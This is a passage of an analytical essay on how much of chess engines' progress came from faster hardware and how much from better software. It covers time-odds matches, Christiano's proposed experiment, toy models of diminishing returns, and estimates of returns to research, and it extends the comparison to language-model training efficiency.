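A small advantage decides more games between near-copies, as in the early tests of chess programs against themselves. An unrelated engine wins and loses some games for reasons other than the improvement, which pulls the score toward 50 percent.

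Hippke also measured Stockfish 8's loss from each halving by playing two copies of the engine against each other, so the losses in the table are probably too large, and Stockfish at the speed of a 1990s computer is probably stronger than its rating there. Estimates of hardware's share of progress are wrong when either the hardware gain or the software gain comes from self-play and the other comes from a mixed rating list. Hyatt avoided this problem in his tests of Crafty by playing every version against the same group of other engines.

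### Odds of a thousand to one

Later testers gave old engines a computing advantage far larger than 32-fold. In the thread *Stockfish 11 at 120k nodes per move* (2020), Roman Zhukov reported a match between Stockfish and Fruit 2.1, a leading engine of 2005. Fruit had 140 minutes per game plus 40 seconds per move, while Stockfish had 8 seconds per game plus 0.04 seconds per move. Fruit searched an average of 275 million nodes per move and Stockfish 187,000. Stockfish won 52 games, drew 37 and lost 11, which puts it about 150 Elo points ahead, plus or minus about 55.

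The compute-equivalent gain between these two engines is therefore more than 1,000. By hippke's figures, Stockfish 8 runs about 100 times as fast on a top desktop processor of 2021 as on an Athlon 64 of the mid-2000s. Hardware thus contributed about 6.6 doublings and software at least 10, so hardware accounts for at most about 40 percent of the total doublings.

Zhukov (2025), in *The future of computer chess*, posted the result again during a long argument about software progress. Christopher Whittington replied that time odds don't account for memory, and that many modern methods became possible only with large memories and fast processors. Memory can't have decided this match, because Zhukov gave Stockfish 8 megabytes for storing positions and Fruit 256. In the thread *Computer chess progress over say the last 20 years?*, a member described an earlier test that ran Stockfish 6 on a modem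 with only 16 megabytes of memory, at 4,200 nodes a second. Its opponent, the 1990s engine MChess, ran at 300,000 nodes a second on a modern computer and scored 1.5 points from 14 games.

The most extreme test so far appears in Chess Engines Diary's *Can a phone beat Magnus Carlsen at chess?* (2025). The tester EvilNalu ran Stockfish 17.1 on a Raspberry Pi Zero, a tiny computer with an old phone processor, and slowed it to 1,600 nodes a second. It played Stockfish 1.0, which ran on a desktop at 1.8 million nodes a second. Stockfish 17.1 scored 36 points from 100 games with a thirtieth of its opponent's time, and 59.5 with a fifteenth, even though Stockfish 1.0 was then searching about 17,000 times as many nodes.

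EvilNalu estimated that Stockfish 17.1 would match the best humans at roughly 100 nodes a second in games of normal length. The estimate depends on a chain of comparisons involving Fritz, which EvilNalu rated at 2800 because it drew a match with Vladimir Kramnik in 2002. Stockfish 1.0 did about 50 points better than Fritz in 100 fast games. A 286 processor from the 1980s might reach 100 nodes a second, but it could not hold the neural network that Stockfish now uses to evaluate positions.

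The network also makes node counts overstate software progress. Meloni found that, at high node counts, Stockfish 13 needed a sixteenth as many nodes with the network as without it. But each node took about twice as long, so the network reduced the computing power needed by a factor of about eight.

The advantage also changes with the amount of search. In late 2025 Kominek compared Stockfish 17.1 with version 1.9.1 from 2011 in *tests of stockfish1.9.1 against new stockfish with a single core*. He matched about 8,000 nodes per move for the new version with 4 million for the old one, a ratio of roughly 500. When he gave the new version about 32,000 nodes, the old one needed 256 million, a ratio of about 8,000. In a separate thread, Uri Blass tested the same two versions at similar odds, 10,000 nodes against 10 million, and could not tell from a few games which side was stronger.

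## Does the answer depend on the level of play and on what counts as software?

The ratio Kominek measured between two Stockfish versions rose sixteenfold at a higher level of play, so any single figure for software progress depends on the level of play used to compare the engines. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, suggested measuring this dependence. He divided progress into better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. He wanted to know how fast software would improve if people put far more research into it, and gains that appear only on bigger computers are weak evidence of that.

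Christiano's experiment consists of two matches between an old and a new engine, each among the best of its time. In the first, the old engine runs on a computer of its own period, and the tester reduces the new engine's computing power until they play equally well. In the second, the new engine runs on a modern computer, and the tester increases the old engine's computing power until they play equally well. For illustration, Christiano supposed that the new engine might need 1 percent of the old hardware, while the old engine might need 10,000 times the new hardware. Software would then have improved 100-fold at the old level of play and 10,000-fold at the modern one. He took the smaller number as a measure of better software alone, and the larger as a measure of better software plus its adaptation to modern hardware. The smaller number could still be too low if programmers had stopped improving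 engines for slow computers.

### The 1995 championship

Christiano compared hardware and software progress at the old level of play in a comment on Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an essay about forecasting AI. The old engine was Fritz, which won the world computer championship in 1995, and the new one was Stockfish 8. Christiano estimated from hippke's graphs that a team with modern software could have won the title with about one-fiftieth of the winner's computing power. By his estimate, a team with the old software and modern hardware could have won it for well under a thousandth of the cost. He concluded that hardware progress had been several times as important as software progress.

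The size of that difference depends on how one counts. Software's factor of 50 is 5.6 doublings and hardware's factor of 1,000 is 10, so hardware supplied at least 64 percent of the doublings. According to hippke's speed figures, a good desktop processor of 2021 ran Stockfish about 12,600 times as fast as a 75 MHz Pentium of 1995. Using that factor instead would raise hardware's share to 71 percent, about two and a half times software's. Christiano gave only rounded numbers, and he noted that he or hippke still had to publish a summary.

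Christiano wrote that at the strength of 2015 engines, software instead looks far more important than hardware, because one basically cannot scale the old programs up to modern performance. Rebel 6's defeat in hippke's test is consistent with this, although hippke did not measure how much more computing Rebel would have needed.

Hippke had earlier forecast that software would account for about 70 percent of the gain over 25 years. He based this on Stockfish, which had gained 700 points in eight years on constant hardware, against 375 points he credited to faster computers. His inputs are inconsistent. He assumed a 400-fold increase in computing power and 70 points per doubling, which gives hardware 605 points rather than 375 and lowers software's share to 54 percent. With the eightfold increase he later used for the same length of time, hardware would add only 210 points and software's share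 would be 77 percent. The 700 points also come from self-play and are probably too high.

### A toy model of diminishing returns

Charlie Steiner, another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, looked at the graphs and wrote down a simple formula for an engine's strength:

Elo = log(log C) + t

C is computing power and t is time, which stands for the state of software. If computing power grows exponentially, so that C = e^t, then log C = t and the formula becomes

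Elo = log t + t

The rate of growth is therefore 1/t + 1, where 1/t comes from hardware and 1 from software. Hardware's share of growth is 1/(1 + t), which falls to half at t = 1 and a quarter at t = 3, so software contributes more than hardware after t = 1.

Steiner left out all constants, so t = 1 does not correspond to a known year. He also assumed that software adds rating points at a steady rate that is the same on every computer, and that each doubling of computing power adds fewer points than the one before. Under these assumptions, total growth should slow from 2 at t = 1 to 1.33 at t = 3. The ratings of the best programs rose fairly steadily between 1985 and 2007, so either the slowdown came at another time or one of the assumptions is wrong. Steiner called the exercise guessing and expected other problems to scale differently.

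The model is still useful for interpreting Christiano's two matches. Suppose the new engine is d points ahead on equal hardware. The old engine catches up when

log C(old) = e^d × log C(new)

If e^d is 2, the old engine needs the square of the new engine's computing power. It needs 1,000 times as much to match a new engine with 1,000 units, and 10,000 times as much to match one with 10,000 units. The compute-equivalent gain grows with the level of play even though the new software adds the same number of points everywhere. Diminishing returns from search could therefore produce a large difference between the two matches, so such a difference doesn't by itself show that programmers adapted their software to bigger computers. The pattern was even steeper for Kominek's engines. When he quadrupled the new version's nodes, the old one needed 64 times as many as before, whereas squaring would predict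 16.

Adaptation should widen the rating gap between two engines when both move to a faster computer. The gap between the two Shredders did widen, from 82 to 103 points, but the margins of error were large. Carl Shulman, whose discussion with Christiano led to the proposed experiment, argued that new algorithms work poorly on old hardware, which would support adaptation. Steiner replied that modern Stockfish beats historical engines with the same resources, except on computers too old to have enough memory to load it. The Fritz result supports Steiner because it shows a large advantage, 50-fold, at the 1995 level, but it doesn't exclude an additional gain from adaptation on faster machines.

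Mark Xu suggested in the same discussion that every method has a range of computing power in which more computing helps, followed by steeply diminishing returns. New methods would then matter mainly because they extend this range, and old and new methods would perform similarly on small computers. Xu said he did not know whether this held for his example, AlphaGo against alpha-beta search. In chess, the 50-fold advantage on slow computers suggests that new methods also do better within the old range.

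### Networks and the computing power behind them

All of these comparisons count the computing power an engine uses during a game. Engines with neural networks also depend on training compute, the computing power used to develop them. Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine based on AlphaZero's design, has a large network that learned from games against itself. It led *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-05* (2022) with 3591 points, 15 ahead of Stockfish 13. Leela ran on a graphics card, a processor that performs many multiplications at once, so the list does not compare the two engines on the same hardware.

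Leela examines far fewer positions per second than a classical engine but evaluates each one more accurately. At the 2022 world championship for chess software, where all engines used identical computers, it scored 6.5 points out of 10 without a loss, according to ChessBase's *Komodo and Ginkgo are 2022 world champions*. On an old processor, however, each evaluation would be very slow. The network on the SSDF list had 30 blocks of 384 filters, which in the usual design means about 80 million weights. The engine applies these to each of the 64 squares, so it needs roughly 5 billion multiplications per position. Even at one multiplication per clock cycle, a 200 MHz Pentium would need about 25 seconds to evaluate one position, and few home computers of the time had enough memory for the weights.

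Smaller networks do better on slow hardware. *Measuring hardware overhang* estimated that Leela would reach a rating of about 3000 on a 200 MHz Pentium at tournament pace, and that Stockfish 8 would need half the computing power for the same rating. Hippke found that neural networks gained slightly more than classical engines from extra computing and lost more when computing was scarce. The hardware overhang therefore depends on the method, because a better classical engine can run on machines people already own, while a large network may need machines that don't exist yet.

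Stockfish adopted a much smaller network in 2020. Its design, known as NNUE, suits ordinary processors because a move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the engine can update most of its earlier calculation instead of starting again. The saving in computing power is about eightfold, based on Meloni's node counts and speeds. But one commenter on Christiano's proposal noted that even this network needs more memory than a 1997 computer had, and recommended Stockfish 11, the last version before the change, for tests on old hardware.

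In Go, the same commenters discussed KataGo, an engine with a network trained on its own games. On a single processor core and with one playout per move, KataGo held a rank of 5 dan on the Online Go Server, which older engines could not reach even on large computing clusters. With one playout, KataGo does almost no search and plays a move to which its network gives a high probability. During training, the engine searched many continuations from each position, and the network was adjusted to give higher probabilities to the moves that the search rated highly. The weights therefore contain some of the results of an enormous amount of earlier search.

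If we compare KataGo with an old engine on the same processor, the whole difference counts as a software gain. The commenter who gave this example instead credited most of the gain to new hardware that made large networks practical, because the main ideas, including Monte Carlo tree search, were fairly old. The two conclusions suit different purposes. A person who installs KataGo on an old computer gets the full gain without having to train the network. A programmer in the 1990s with the same ideas could not have trained it, so the gain does not show what better ideas would have achieved on the computers of that time.

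Christiano wanted to exclude knowledge that took more computing to produce than the old engine's programmers could have obtained, because counting it would overstate the returns to human research. He therefore chose Stockfish 8 to compare with Fritz. But the development of Stockfish 8 also relied heavily on modern computers. Its developers tested proposed changes on Fishtest, a system that plays large numbers of games on many machines. If half of all games are draws, an improvement of two rating points exceeds the 95 percent margin of error only after almost 60,000 games. A programmer with a few computers in 1995 could not have run many tests of this size, and would have had to keep or reject small changes largely by judgment.

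In the forum discussion to which Zhukov had contributed his Fruit match, Thorsten Czub argued that Stockfish's network was a side effect of Leela's use of graphics cards. Kominek agreed that hardware had made many software ideas possible. He described the Stockfish team's machines as effectively a supercomputer cluster and wrote that the engine would not exist if its developers had only phones. In his view, hardware and software advances cause each other, and nobody can fully separate their effects. This is a good objection to treating a 50 or 70 percent share as a measure of what caused progress. The four-way comparison is still a valid way to measure something narrower, the strength a finished engine adds on a given computer.

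### Returns to testing in Stockfish

A rate of past progress is not enough to answer Grace's original question, how fast AI software might improve, because that progress may have required ever more effort. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, related Stockfish's progress to the effort behind it, with an equation from growth economics:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

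A is the efficiency of the software, I is research effort and θ is a constant. A larger β means improvements more quickly become harder to find, and a larger λ means extra effort speeds up progress more. The ratio r = λ/β measures the returns to research. If effort keeps growing at a steady rate, efficiency eventually grows r times as fast.

In a simple model of AI that does its own research, research effort grows in proportion to A, and the right-hand side becomes θ × A^(λ−β). Progress then speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when r is below 1. The model leaves out everything else that research needs, including computers for experiments.

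Erdil and colleagues measured effort by the number of Fishtest tests completed per day and efficiency by 255 ratings of Stockfish versions. They estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. A cruder method is to divide the growth rate of efficiency, 55 percent a year, by that of testing, 23 percent a year, which gives 2.4. This estimate would be correct if efficiency had settled into steady growth. But a project can keep improving for years even if its effort stays constant, and dividing the growth rates attributes all of that improvement to the growth in effort.

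The estimate of 0.83 for r also depends on how many rating points a doubling of speed adds, a number that caused problems in Grace's calculation too. Erdil and colleagues converted ratings to efficiency at about 99 points per doubling. The estimate of r is inversely proportional to this number, so 82 points would raise r to 1. We should not simply substitute the 70 points from mixed rating lists, because the efficiency series relies on the Stockfish project's own ratings, which come from self-play. But using a constant value for 2013 to 2024 is a rough approximation, because each doubling adds less at higher levels of play.

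The measure of effort has two other problems. Contributors may run more tests when they have promising ideas, so the ideas may cause some of the testing. Erdil and colleagues did not correct for this. The number of tests also leaves out the computing power used to train the network, even though the network's arrival in 2020 produced a conspicuous jump in efficiency. The evidence that testing affected progress at all is statistically significant (p = 0.004), but Erdil and colleagues considered it weaker than they would have liked.

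### Scale dependence in language models

Researchers have found the same dependence on scale in language models. Ho and colleagues had estimated that training efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce this gain by removing individual improvements from a small Transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. Together, the changes they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain.

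They then trained Transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, at several sizes. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. They extended these trends to a large 2023 training budget and estimated a total gain of about 3,360-fold. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers contributed a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and training data a factor of 3.7, and improvements that work equally well at every scale a factor of 2.6.

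At a budget of 10^16 operations, the total gain might be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Gundlach and colleagues allow for a decade of hardware progress. As with Fritz and Stockfish, hardware contributes more than software at the low level and less at the high one. The figure for 2023 is uncertain because their largest models had fewer than 30 million parameters, while the budget they extrapolated to was 1.3 × 10^22 operations. A small error in the measured trend would become large when extrapolated that far. They also had little earlier work to guide their tuning of larger LSTMs.

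The choice of baseline can create the appearance of progress. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of Transformers that all use the same improvement, a design called mixture of experts, and differ only in training compute. The series' efficiency grows by about 63 percent a year when compared with LSTMs but stays at twofold throughout when compared with ordinary Transformers. The first comparison therefore appears to show exponential software progress, even though no new algorithm is introduced during the series. The compute-equivalent gain between two fixed chess engines grows in the same way when the newer one gets a faster computer.

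This affects forecasts of what would happen if AI took over AI research. The usual model multiplies the quality of algorithms by training compute, so better algorithms help at any scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme alternative in which better algorithms raise capability only when there is enough training compute to use them. A sudden improvement in algorithms would then bring limited gains until developers had built more computers. The LSTM experiments suggest something between these models, since Transformers still helped at small scales, but less than at large ones.

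### Is chess a typical case?

One commenter on Christiano's proposal thought that the results would say little about AI even if the experiment worked perfectly. Chess has an unusually long record, which implies unusually slow progress, and people study it because the record is so regular. In some other fields, a single paper has made an impossible task easy, and in others nearly all gains have come from hardware. The commenter asked for a reason to expect future AI progress to resemble progress in chess, other than that chess is easy to measure.

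Christiano agreed that board games are a selected group, because they had an obvious simple method to start with, so progress began early. But among problems that people already cared about, he knew of very few sudden breakthroughs of the kind the commenter described. He also considered machine learning "a slow accumulation of little tricks", much like chess. He thought the main advantage of chess is that the measure of performance has stayed the same, while image recognition researchers kept moving to harder tasks. He wanted similar data on other problems, such as factoring numbers, and expected someone who had studied several fields to predict a new one better than someone who had studied none.

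Erdil and colleagues provide a small comparison of this kind. The range for Stockfish in the table follows from its standard error.

| Field | Estimate of r | 90% range | Measure of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 0.83 | 0.58–1.07 | Tests per day |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | Authors of papers |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | Authors of papers |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | Authors of papers |
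| SAT solving | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | Authors of papers |

Stockfish has the lowest estimated returns to research, but only the range for SAT solving, the search for values that make a logical formula true, lies entirely above its estimate. The SAT estimate has a weak basis, because Erdil and colleagues started from a study that credited software with at least as much progress as hardware, and assumed that hardware had doubled in efficiency every two years. For each field other than chess, they had a single figure for the pace of software progress, and they measured research effort by counting authors instead of tests. The comparison gives some reason to suspect that returns to research are lower in chess than in machine learning, but the difference could also come from the different measures of effort.

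The commenter worried that chess had progressed unusually slowly, but Grace had warned of a bias toward fast progress. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) notes that she suggested treating her estimates as optimistic. Both kinds of selection are plausible, and they bias a forecast for AI in opposite directions.
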